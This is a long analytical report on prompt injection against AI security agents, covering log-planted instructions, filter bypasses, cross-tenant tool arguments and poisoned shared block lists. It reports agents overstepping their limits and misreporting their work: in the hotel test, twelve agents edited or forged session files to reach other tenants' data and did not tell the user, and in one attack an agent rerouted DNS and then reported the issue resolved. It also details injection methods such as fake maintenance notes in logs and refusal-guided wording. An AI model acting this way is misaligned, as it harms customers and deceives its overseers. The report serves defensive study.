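The most effective texts looked like ordinary maintenance notes. GPT-4o ignored one crude instruction in all five trials but followed a note citing a made-up company procedure in all five. Devstral 2's stated reason for its actions was that the log documented the fix. Engineers do write fixes into logs and incident reports, and an agent that never used them would be a poor debugger. Security logs pose the same difficulty, because analysts want to find genuine notes explaining that a strange command belongs to an approved test.

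Telling the agent to report its findings and not carry out fixes greatly reduced how often it ran the planted command. With that instruction, Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1.9%, and every other model in less than 1%. An agent that only sorts alerts for human analysts could work under this rule, but the agents that Blackpoint Cyber and Pondurance sell could not, because they are meant to suspend accounts without waiting for a person. Withholding the tools for carrying out fixes is safer than telling the agent not to use them, and Shah also recommends it.

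Shah's test probably overstates the danger to a provider because its agents could type any command, whereas a commercial agent may be limited to a short list of permitted actions. But it may also understate the danger, because the planted texts were never changed, even when they failed. Shah also did not validate the simple pattern matching that the software used to decide which commands were dangerous. Every agent worked on the systems of one owner, so the test doesn't show whether a hijacked agent would target another customer.

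### Filters miss instructions that look like logs

Cloud companies sell filters that scan text for prompt injection before it reaches a model. Shah tested several filters on the same 32 texts. Microsoft's caught one, the crudest of the set, and Google's caught none. An open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not scan the logs because it does not inspect the results of tool calls.

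The filters caught the same texts once Shah removed the log formatting around them. Shah argues that developers trained the filters on blatant commands, and that timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted instruction look like routine output. This weakness is especially serious for a security provider, because nearly everything its agent reads arrives in that format. Shah reported the bypass to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover such bypasses. He wrote the texts by hand. He tested them in April 2026, so the companies may have improved their filters since.

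Checking what the agent is about to do worked somewhat better, because dangerous commands have recognisable patterns, though Shah reports no catch rate for this. Such a check would miss planted text that only corrupts a summary, since the agent issues no command.

### A blocked request that took over a domain

Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, presented a more worrying result at the DEF CON hacker conference on 9 August 2026. It calls the technique "Ghostjacking". Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* explains how it works with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of websites. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious request, it logs the request word for word. Tenet put its instructions inside a request the firewall was certain to block.

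According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the planted text sat in the field that identifies the browser and posed as a finding from a security scanner. Someone then asked an AI coding agent to review the blocked requests. The agent responded to the fake finding by changing the company's DNS records, which control where its web traffic and email go, so that both went to the attacker's domain. It could do this because its owner had given it permission to change Cloudflare settings. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then reported the problem as resolved.

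Tenet says that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the set-up that Cloudflare recommends. The coverage does not give the number of trials, and if there were only ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result. Infosecurity Magazine's report that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable seems to be based on the share of those companies that use Cloudflare or Datadog, a service that collects errors and performance data from software. SC Media reports that at least 48 organisations have the risky Cloudflare arrangement itself, six of them in the Fortune 500.

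In this test, Claude Code was running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never ran a planted command word for word in LogJack. The two tests used different software around the model, and the attackers put in different amounts of effort. Shah wrote 32 texts and didn't revise them. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet also had one AI session attack another and used each refusal to learn which wording the target would accept. It isn't clear whether the firewall attack came from that process. Still, an attacker can buy access to the same model and practice in private before planting anything, and a score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure the effect of that practice.

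Tenet ran similar attacks through Datadog and through Sentry, which collects error reports from developers' software. Both accept reports from anyone who holds a certain key, and Tenet found thousands of such keys in public places. In the Sentry version, Sentry's own AI, Seer, read the false report first and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then acted on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. Security providers whose systems pass work from one agent to the next, as CORTEX does, face a similar risk. If an early agent includes an attacker's reassurance in its summary, a later agent may have no sign that it came from the attacker.

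An earlier version of the Sentry attack is the only evidence here from outside a laboratory. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes Tenet's claim that AI assistants at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm, ran its test code after it planted fake error reports. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. Sentry responded with a content filter. This suggests that agents in ordinary use can be vulnerable to planted reports, but these were coding assistants on developers' machines, so the episode doesn't measure how vulnerable a security agent would be.

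### How the newest models do

Models released since Sonnet 4.6 are often much harder to steer. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. It uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

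OpenAI's results also show that its models resist planted text less reliably than attacks from a hostile user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through the chat and higher ones for attacks that came through tools or outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so roughly one indirect attack in 35 got through.

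Gray Swan published its own comparison in late 2026, which it says it funds itself. Its injection score is the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the best and worst results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table shows these next to Anthropic's results. The two sets of attacks may differ, so small gaps between the sources mean little.

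| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

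The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and most of the providers described earlier do not say which one they use. The weakest models in the table are open-weight, and a security provider might prefer such a model because it can run on the provider's own computers, so customers' logs never leave its premises. A provider might also choose a less capable model to save money, since sorting alerts means reading a lot of text, but GPT-5.6 Luna was more than twice as easy to compromise as Sol.

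A model can also be strong in one setting and weak in another. In Anthropic's browser tests, 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded without added safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on either model or on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution for browsers, but noted OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never go away entirely. Anthropic's safeguards scan what the agent reads and separately block risky tool calls. Anthropic tested them in its own products, and a provider that builds an agent on the bare model would have to supply its own safeguards.

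The strongest models also seem to have weaknesses that standard tests miss. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says its own benchmark has produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon (PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*), though this is a vendor's claim about its own test. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. Forged structure in logs works in a similar way.

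### A low rate and many tries

The risk from a 0.2% failure rate depends on how many different planted texts an attacker can get the model to read, not on how many log lines a provider's agent searches. The agent may search millions of lines, but nearly all of them contain no attack, and it reads only the ones that its alerts and searches bring up.

Getting an agent to read planted text can be easy. Failed web requests can raise alerts, as they did in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, and an attacker can send hundreds of them. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that one succeeds. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker trained on earlier models had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but it broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Extra scanning of tool results reduced the number of broken scenarios to four.

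If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken about 27 scenarios. The actual number was half that, so the successes must have clustered in some scenarios while others resisted every attempt. A provider that runs one agent, with one set of instructions and tools, for all 200 of its customers may resemble a single scenario. If that scenario is one of the weak ones, an attacker could exploit it through whichever customer has the most exposed web server.

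Attacking a real company's agent is harder than attacking the one in Anthropic's test. Anthropic notes that its test lets the attacker practise on the exact target and retry freely, whereas an outsider usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated tries raise the risk of detection. Someone who plants text in a log also gets no reply and has to infer from what happens next whether it worked. The failed attempts stay in the log, where an analyst may find them. However, internet-facing servers receive so much automated probing that a few hundred odd requests might not attract much attention.

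The newest published results, for Opus 5, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini 4 models, also have no separate score for how often a planted note makes an agent close a genuine alert. Anthropic's competition attacks count as successful when the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking data or destroying files. Closing a genuine alert is a different kind of failure, because closing alerts is part of the agent's job. Pandey and Bhujang measured this failure directly, but only on a model from 2024.

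## How can an agent hijacked in one customer's case act on another customer?

Text planted at customer A harms customer B only if the hijacked agent can make a tool call that takes effect in B's systems. The most direct way is for the agent to write B's identifier into the call. Many tools allow this, and the permission check passes because the provider is authorized to work in both customers' systems. The agent might also reach B's systems through a flaw in how the platform separates customers, or by passing instructions to another agent with wider access. Researchers have demonstrated parts of each route, but nobody has published a test of any of them at a security provider.

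### The tenant as a tool argument

Suppose the provider with 200 customers gives its agent a tool that isolates machines, and the tool takes two arguments, the customer and the machine. The intruder on customer A's server has dropped a file whose name contains instructions. The attack would then run as follows:

1. The agent opens A's alert and searches A's logs, and the results bring the file name into the model's context.
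2. The model follows the planted text and calls the isolation tool with customer B in one argument and one of B's servers in the other.
3. The tool checks whether the agent's credential covers customer B. It does, since the provider defends B as well.
4. The tool isolates the server, and B's staff can no longer use it.

The log shows the provider's agent isolating a machine at one of the provider's customers, which is part of its job. Nobody has stolen a password or forged anything.

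This kind of check works well for ordinary software. When an analyst picks customer B from a menu, the program sends B's identifier, and an attacker who wanted it to send a different one would have to alter the program or steal the login. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a September preprint, that this doesn't hold for a language model, which composes its tool-call arguments from everything in its context, including the attacker's text.

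An AI model that has authority beyond its current task and chooses which part of that authority to use has been called a stochastic deputy, a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. Its choice can differ between identical inputs, and it receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, which programmers could have fixed by making each request carry its own permission, because a compiler handles a given request the same way every time. Testing a model a thousand times can estimate how often it fails but can't prove that it won't.

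The paper expresses the consequence as a formula. Let *p* be the login the agent uses, E(*p*) its entitlement, and Rows(*t*) the records that belong to tenant *t*. One successful injection can then reach

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), over every tenant *t* in E(*p*).

The symbol ⋃ denotes a union, here the combined records of all those tenants. If the provider's agent uses a credential that covers 200 customers, one file name planted at customer A can expose the records of all 200, whereas a credential that covers only A would limit the exposure to A's records. The formula describes reading, but the same reasoning applies to any response action the credential permits.

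The formula gives an upper limit, not a probability. Baig and colleagues assume the attacker controls everything the agent does, so their argument holds regardless of how well a model resists hijacking. A real attacker needs an agent that follows the attacker's instructions, a tool that can do harm, and a way to identify customer B.

### A test on hotel bookings

Baig and colleagues also measured how often agents retrieve another customer's data. Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, a Saudi company whose software manages bookings for many hotels, its tenants, in one shared database. The test agent's login gave it access to three hotels, but its task involved only one. It could reach the bookings only through a tool server, which held the only database credentials. A trial counted as a leak if the server returned any record from another hotel. The researchers checked this in the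 server's log because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong.

They compared three versions of the booking tool:

- **Tenant argument:** the agent names a hotel, and the server checks that the login covers it.
- **No tenant argument:** the agent can only ask for bookings, and the server takes the hotel from the current session.
- **Tenant argument plus a rule:** the tool works as in the first version, but the agent has a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any text that asks for it.

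The request for another hotel's data also came in different forms. In some trials, the user asked for it and gave an ordinary business reason, such as comparing properties. In others, the user's message contained a fake system directive, or the request was in a guest note within a booking that the tool returned. Only the guest note resembles an attack through telemetry, because an intruder at customer A can't type into the provider's own chat window.

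The researchers ran 373 trials with eight models, a few of them harmless controls. The table shows leaks out of the number of trials.

| Model | Business reason, tenant argument | Fake directive, tenant argument | Planted note, tenant argument | Business reason, no tenant argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
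| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 13 |
| Two small open-weight models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| All models | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 | 12 of 56 |

The server handed over the data all 26 times an agent named another hotel for a business reason, because it checked only whether the login covered the hotel. The number of agents that asked is more informative. The three GPT-5.6 models never asked, and every other model asked in every trial. Claude Opus 5 refused all the fake directives and planted notes but complied with the polite request all 18 times.

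Several agents raised doubts about authorisation but supplied the data anyway. One said that a successful tool call didn't prove the user had permission, asked the user to confirm, and still included the other hotel's figures. Such a request may well be legitimate, since a provider's analysts have good reasons to compare customers, for instance when one attacker is targeting several of them. Neither the tool nor the model can tell from the wording who really wants the comparison.

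The planted note is the test that applies to an attacker who can only write in logs, and it led to 9 leaks in 66 trials. All nine came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed the note in half of its 18 trials, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 71%. It is also an older model than the Gemini 4 versions that did well in Gray Swan's comparison. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had no leaks, but they had so few trials that their true rates could be as high as about one in five. Anthropic's much larger test of Opus 5 suggests a far lower rate for that model. Every model faced the same planted text, so the test also doesn't measure how much an attacker could improve with practice.

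A model's response to one kind of attack also predicted little about its response to another. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the fake directive all 18 times but never obeyed the planted note.

The standing rule seemed to work on Opus 5, which leaked in all 18 trials of the business request without the rule and in none of 18 with it. GPT-5.6 didn't leak in 15 trials with the rule, but it hadn't leaked without the rule either, so its result isn't evidence that the rule works. Baig and colleagues did not test the rule on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, the models that most needed it.

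### How twelve agents got round the narrower tool

Without the tenant argument, the server accepted no call that named another hotel in any of the 56 trials with a business request, but twelve agents got the data another way. The test software kept the session's hotel in an ordinary text file, and these agents had a shell, a tool for running commands on the computer. Seven changed the hotel in that file, and the other five wrote a new file and pointed the server to it. Nobody had suggested this, and none of the agents told the user.

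The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar session files, so it caught five cases and missed seven. They found the other seven by checking which hotel was active at each call. A provider that watches only for unfamiliar credentials could miss an agent that edits the one it already has.

The shell alone did not cause the forgeries. Baig and colleagues ran Opus 5 with the same tools 15 times with a shell and 15 times without, and it forged nothing in either case. The GPT-5.6 models also had a shell and didn't forge. An agent needs some way to write to the file, but whether it uses it to forge depends on the model, and a provider may not notice when an update changes that.

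Some agents instead used the session file of a neighbouring trial. The server recorded their actions under the trial that owned the file, so one Claude agent seemed to have obeyed an injected instruction when another agent was responsible. A provider that runs many customers' agents side by side could face the same confusion. If an agent working for customer A used customer B's session, B's record would show an action by B's own agent, and investigators might look for the planted text in the wrong customer's logs.

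Fandaqah's live system uses a digitally signed list of hotels carried in the login, not a plain file. An agent can't alter the list without the signing key, and the live server refused all seven kinds of missing or tampered credentials that the researchers sent. The researchers' remedies build on that signed list, and some of them slow the database considerably.

The study is limited as evidence about security providers. It is a preprint in which the researchers tested their own design on one company's system. Every trial involved reading hotel data, and none involved changing a customer's systems. A model might be less likely to cut off an unrelated customer's server than to add up a column of figures, or more likely if isolating servers is its normal work.

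The guarantee that Baig and colleagues aim for would also not be enough for a provider. Their design keeps an agent within its login's entitlement, which they acknowledge may cover more than the session's one tenant. If the login covers 200 customers, an agent working for A can read B's logs without exceeding the entitlement. Removing the argument helps a provider only if something other than the model also ties the session to one customer.

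### What Google's and CrowdStrike's tools allow

Google runs an MCP server that lets agents use its cloud SIEM, Google Security Operations (SecOps). According to Google Cloud's *Configure MCP*, the server needs a customer ID, a project ID and a region. In Antigravity, Google's application for working with agents, the user creates a folder for each tenant with a small file containing these values, which the program loads when it starts. In Gemini Enterprise, the user tells the chatbot to remember the customer ID for all later queries. A Google page for developers also recommends putting the ID in the agent's instructions and telling the agent to use it for "EVERY request".

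In each arrangement, the model receives the customer ID as text and has to copy it into its calls. The instruction to use only A's ID resembles the standing rule in the hotel test, and planted text can contradict it. The ID also determines which customer a response action affects. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool that carries out actions on an alert requires both a customer ID and the alert's ID.

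Google's server limits each call to the access rights of the agent's identity, which administrators grant project by project. The set-up guide lists two administrator roles among those to request and mentions narrower custom roles as an option. If a provider gave one identity these roles in every customer's project, a call with customer B's ID would succeed while the agent was working on customer A's case. Google would refuse that call if each customer's agent had a separate identity with roles only in that customer's project.

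An older version of the server, which users run on their own computers, makes the choice of tenant more explicit. Google's *Chronicle Security Operations (SecOps) MCP Server* describes the customer ID as an optional argument on each tool, and its example searches for suspicious commands under a "different-customer-id". If the model omits the ID, the server presumably uses the one in its start-up settings. Google's package listing for this server includes tools that switch off a log feed, delete one permanently, or add an exclusion so that certain events no longer trigger a detection rule. If its credential covered both customers, an agent hijacked in customer A's case could stop customer B's logs from arriving before an intruder went in. One sample configuration approves three lookup tools in advance, including event search, so reading another tenant's events might need no human approval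 even if deleting a feed did.

The attacker still has to identify customer B. A Google customer ID is a long random value that nobody could guess, so text planted in A's logs would have to lead the agent to B's ID. An agent with access to files might find it easily, since Google's suggested layout puts the tenants' folders next to each other. An agent with only the SecOps tools and A's ID might have no way to learn it. This obstacle was absent from the hotel test because the request for a comparison already named the other hotel.

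With CrowdStrike's open-source server, falcon-mcp, the provider can choose the customer instead of leaving that choice to the model. CrowdStrike's *Flight Control (MSSP)* explains that the provider starts the server with its parent credentials and can name one child account, which every tool then works on until the server stops. To cover several customers, the provider runs several copies, each on its own network port. An agent connected only to customer A's copy has no argument in which to name customer B, so an attack that relies on a tenant argument fails there.

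The parent credentials are still inside the server, however, and the set-up leaves several ways to reach other customers:

- If the provider names no child account, the server runs at the level of the parent. CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* lists tools that can change policies for malware prevention, firewalls and response. Because policies written in the parent are available in every child, a hijacked agent might weaken the defences of many customers with one edit.
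- If a provider connects one agent to several copies, the agent can choose between them. Its choice of server then does the work that a tenant argument would have done.
- The copies accept network requests without a password by default. As CrowdStrike's *Configuration* explains, only programs on the same computer can connect unless the operator changes a setting, and CrowdStrike advises adding a key in that case. The documented example with several customers runs the copies side by side with no key. An agent with a shell on that computer could contact B's copy even though nobody had connected it to B.
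- CrowdStrike recommends that developers keep the credentials in a settings file. An agent that could read the file could start a new copy of the server for any child account.

The last two would require the agent to leave the tool and use the computer around it, roughly as the twelve agents in the hotel test did. An attacker with the parent credentials could also easily find other customers. Praetorian's *CrowdStrike Flight Control*, a guide to another security product, describes connecting that product once with a parent account, after which it finds the child accounts automatically.

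CrowdStrike is moving users to CrowdStrike MCP, a newer server that it hosts itself. CrowdStrike's *falcon-mcp*, the older server's download page, recommends the hosted version for most teams and limits future updates of the old one to security and dependency fixes. The hosted version controls access to tools through the roles that customers already manage in CrowdStrike's platform, which logs the activity. CrowdStrike's comparison of the two servers does not cover child accounts, so it is unclear whether the hosted server ties a session to one child account. If it relies on roles alone, an agent whose role covers all the child accounts might be able to move between them.

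| Server | What sets the customer | What a hijacked agent in A's case could do to B |
|---|---|---|
| Google SecOps, hosted | An ID that the model writes into each call | Read or act, if its identity has rights at B and it can find B's ID |
| Google SecOps, run by the user | An optional argument on each tool | The same, including deleting log feeds |
| falcon-mcp with one child account | A start-up setting | Nothing through its own tools, but perhaps something through a shell |
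| falcon-mcp with no child account | The parent account | Possibly change policies that B shares |
| CrowdStrike MCP, hosted | Not documented | Depends on the agent's role and on how sessions work |

These conclusions come from the companies' documentation, and no public report describes an attack of this kind through either company's servers. A provider can make Google's design safe by using separate identities, but connecting one agent to everything would make CrowdStrike's design unsafe. CrowdStrike's older server starts out safer as long as the provider remembers to name the child account.

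### When the platform's own separation fails

The attacks described so far use access the provider legitimately has. A flaw in the platform could let someone reach tenants outside that access, and then the entitlement would no longer limit the damage.

The clearest recent example is a flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that handles sign-ins for Microsoft 365 and Azure. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, described it in September 2025 in *One Token to Rule Them All*. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with one another. Mollema requested an actor token in his own test tenant and put it inside a second token that named a different tenant and one of its users. Azure AD Graph, an old Microsoft interface for managing directories, accepted the second token without requiring a signature or checking that the actor token came from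 the named tenant.

An attacker could have impersonated a global administrator this way in almost any organisation that used Entra ID. Reading data through the interface left no record in the victim's tenant. Mollema reported the flaw in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within days. Microsoft found no sign in its own records that anyone had abused it, but customers had little chance of checking for themselves without logs of these reads.

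The flaw was unrelated to AI agents, but it matters here because no limit a provider can set would have prevented its use. The forged token would have worked even if a customer had refused its provider all access or restricted access to one small group of the provider's staff. A provider that gives each agent a credential for one customer is still relying on the platform to enforce the boundary between customers.

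Smaller errors of this kind may be common in software that keeps many customers in one database. Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the links between tables in Fandaqah's database crossed from one hotel to another at least once. For the worst link, 15.72% of the rows did. Hotels share a register of guests, so a booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. A tool that filters the bookings by hotel but then looks up the guests without a filter would return the names and phone numbers of other hotels' guests. The researchers built their own software to prevent this and didn't run the unsafe lookup on live data.

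They describe another error that is harder to see. Opening a database connection takes time, so programs often keep connections open and reuse them. If the program fails to reset the tenant between uses, the next user gets the previous user's access. Every query is correct, and the log shows nothing unusual. An agent could trigger this error without an attacker, simply because it sends many queries. An attacker who hijacked the agent could look for the error deliberately, but would have far fewer ways to do so if the agent were limited to a few well-defined tools than if it had a shell.

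### One agent instructing another

Even if a provider gives each customer a separate agent with a narrow credential, an attack could still spread between customers if the agents read each other's output. Suppose agent A can reach only customer A, but it writes a summary for a coordinating agent that can reach every customer. Planted text that survives in the summary then reaches a model with wider access.

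Tenet's attack through Sentry passed from one product's agent to another's in this way. ServiceNow, whose software many IT departments use to handle support tickets, offers a closer parallel. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed that an agent with a harmless job could read a ticket containing planted instructions and recruit a more powerful agent to change records. ServiceNow's default settings placed agents in the same team and let them find each other. The second agent worked with the permissions of the employee who had started the task, not those of the ticket's author. ServiceNow regarded the behaviour as intended and clarified its documentation. The demonstration stayed inside one organisation, so it shows an attacker gaining authority but not moving between customers.

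An agent can also copy planted text into its output and so pass it to other agents. For *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) wrote emails that made an AI email assistant include the same instructions in its replies, which then affected the assistants that received them. They tested this on assistants they built in a laboratory, using models that are now old. Newer models would probably resist the original wording, but the mechanism needs only agents that read what other agents write.

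Security products now connect agents in this way by design. The falcon-mcp server has a module that lets outside agents call the agents of Charlotte AI, CrowdStrike's assistant. CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 2 September that any third-party agent could connect to its platform, and its own agents to outside tools. Whether this creates a path between customers depends on whose permissions the called agent uses. A hijacked agent gains no extra access if the called agent uses the caller's permissions, but if the called agent uses its own, the potential damage depends on the agents' combined permissions and is no longer limited by the first agent's narrow credential. The same announcement describes a memory that agents share "across every agent, investigation, and tenant". Planted evidence might spread through that memory without any agent calling another.

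Agents could also reach each other through the logs. Google's user-run server includes a tool that adds raw log entries to a tenant, and the customer ID is again an optional argument. A hijacked agent with a wide credential could write the attacker's text into customer B's logs, where the agent that handles B's alerts might read it. This would help an attacker if the first agent could only read and write logs, while B's agent could isolate machines or disable accounts. It would also work even if customer B had no public web server. Nobody has published a test of this path. It would require an agent that can write to logs in several tenants, a second agent that acts on what it reads there, and two successful injections in a row.

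The chance that two injections both succeed depends on how alike the agents are. If each agent independently resisted 98% of attempts, an attacker would hijack both about once in 2,500 tries. But a provider probably runs the same model with the same instructions for every customer, so text that worked on A's agent would be much more likely to work on B's.

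## Can planted evidence harm other customers without any access rule being broken?

In principle it can, because providers use what they learn at one customer to protect the rest. If ransomware appears at customer A on Monday night, the provider wants its other 199 customers to block the same file by Tuesday morning. It therefore keeps shared stores of knowledge, and an agent that can reach only A's systems may still be allowed to write to those stores. Customer B's systems then act on what the agent wrote, even though the agent never has to name B in a tool call or use a credential that covers B.

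| Shared store | Who writes to it | What an attacker at A could do | What happens at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block lists | Analysts, detection software, outside lists, possibly agents | Involve a legitimate file or domain in an attack | B's machines refuse the file or domain |
| Detection rules | Specialist staff, increasingly agents | Stage an attack that resembles normal work | Normal work at B raises alarms or triggers lockouts |
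| Suppression rules | Analysts and agents dealing with false alarms | Repeat a harmless version of a real technique | The real technique raises no alarm at B |
| Response playbooks | Senior analysts, or agents that learn from past cases | Get a harmful step recorded as the right response | The step runs during B's next incident |
| Agent memory and past cases | Usually the agent itself | Plant text or a misleading verdict in a case | The agent relies on that case when it judges B's alert |

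Shared defensive updates have disabled customers' machines by accident, and researchers have poisoned agents' rules and memories in tests. There is no public report of anyone planting evidence at one customer of a security provider to harm another, and no published test of it. Vendors reveal little about which shared stores their agents are allowed to change.

### Block lists

A block list names the files, internet addresses and domains that customers' machines should refuse. It usually identifies a file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so identical copies have the same hash on every machine.

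These lists contain doubtful entries even without an attacker. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Digital Hygiene using Historical DNS Data* (2021) examined the list used by one DNS firewall, a service that blocks or reports lookups of suspicious domains. The list held over 300,000 domains and subdomains, nearly all from free public sources. Most were benign, and at least several seemed to be there by mistake.

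An attacker could add to such mistakes on purpose. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) suggests that someone could feed plausible but false reports to a sharing platform so that the organisations using it flag legitimate activity, then hide a real attack among the false alarms. This is a theory that the paper does not test.

At the provider with 200 customers, the intruder on customer A's server could do something similar through the agent. Suppose the intruder chooses a public file-delivery domain. Anyone can publish code there, and many websites and business programs load parts of their software from it.

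1. The intruder publishes a malicious script there, and A's server downloads and runs it.
2. The EDR raises several alerts. The agent finds that the server contacted the domain just before each malicious step and had never contacted it before.
3. The agent concludes that the domain distributes malware, which is true of that one script, and adds the whole domain to the shared block list.
4. The EDR on all 30,000 machines starts to refuse connections to the domain. Programs and web pages that depend on it stop working at every customer.
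5. Customer B's staff see a message that their security software has blocked a malicious domain. They may think they are under attack and hesitate to lift the block.

Nobody hijacked the agent in this example. It followed no planted instruction and relied on genuine evidence, so a model that resists every prompt injection could still make this mistake. A fixed playbook that blocked every domain seen in a confirmed attack would also make it.

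The same thing could happen with a file. In the Kaseya attack, blocking the hash of the malicious library would have been safe, but blocking the hash of the genuine Microsoft program that loaded it would have stopped that version of the program on any machine that still used it.

Providers can check how many customers use a file or domain before blocking it, and they can keep a list of things never to block. But the check requires information from other customers. An agent that can see only A's data is safer against the attacks in the previous section, but it can't tell on its own that half the other customers depend on the domain. An attacker's best targets would be too obscure for the list but common among the provider's customers, such as a component of the booking software that many dental practices use.

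### Accidents that reached every customer

On 24 April 2017, Webroot, an antivirus company whose customers included many MSPs, distributed a faulty rule that made its software identify legitimate Windows system files as malware and quarantine them, so Windows could not use them. The software also labelled Facebook a phishing site. Webroot said the rule was live for 13 minutes. Withdrawing it didn't restore the quarantined files, and MSPs had to repair the damage across their clients. This is the closest real parallel to the block-list example, because the update channel worked as intended and only the judgement was wrong.

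The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was much larger. At 04:09 UTC the company sent new detection content to Windows machines running Falcon, its EDR product. CrowdStrike's later analysis found that the content relied on 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. The program crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed too. CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again at each restart, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand. Parametrix, a cloud-outage insurer, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion among the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

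The CrowdStrike outage came from a software error, not a false verdict about a file. An ordinary block-list entry would crash Windows only if it named something Windows needs. But the outage shows how far shared defensive content can spread before its owner can withdraw it, and that withdrawing it doesn't repair machines that have already acted on it. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such content in stages.

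### Did Kaspersky plant false samples?

Two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, have accused it of doing this deliberately. In August 2015 Joseph Menn of Reuters reported their claim that the company had secretly tried for more than a decade to make rivals' products flag harmless files, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said staff inserted malicious-looking code into a common legitimate file and submitted the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal, a website where security companies pool their verdicts on suspicious files. According to them, staff hoped rivals' software would treat the altered file and the original as the same and remove the original from customers' computers. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast as targets.

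Kaspersky denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors into false positives and said such conduct would be unethical. It also said it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated it into flagging files from the games platform Steam and two large internet companies.

The allegation against Kaspersky remains unproven, but the evidence that somebody was planting samples is stronger. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that customers called in March 2013 because Microsoft's software had quarantined printer code. His team found that someone had altered a legitimate file to make it look bad, and later found thousands of similar cases. He didn't say who was responsible.

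Kaspersky had also openly demonstrated how readily security companies copied one another. By its own account, it created ten harmless files, told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious, and found within a week and a half that up to 14 other companies had flagged them too. Those companies had no access to each other's systems and had only agreed to learn from the same shared data, as a provider's customers do.

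### Detection and suppression rules

A detection rule that an agent writes from a single incident at customer A may be too broad. For example, a rule meant to catch an intruder misusing a remote support tool might treat every use of the tool as hostile. Other customers would then get false alarms whenever their IT contractor logged in, or lose the connection if the provider blocked it automatically.

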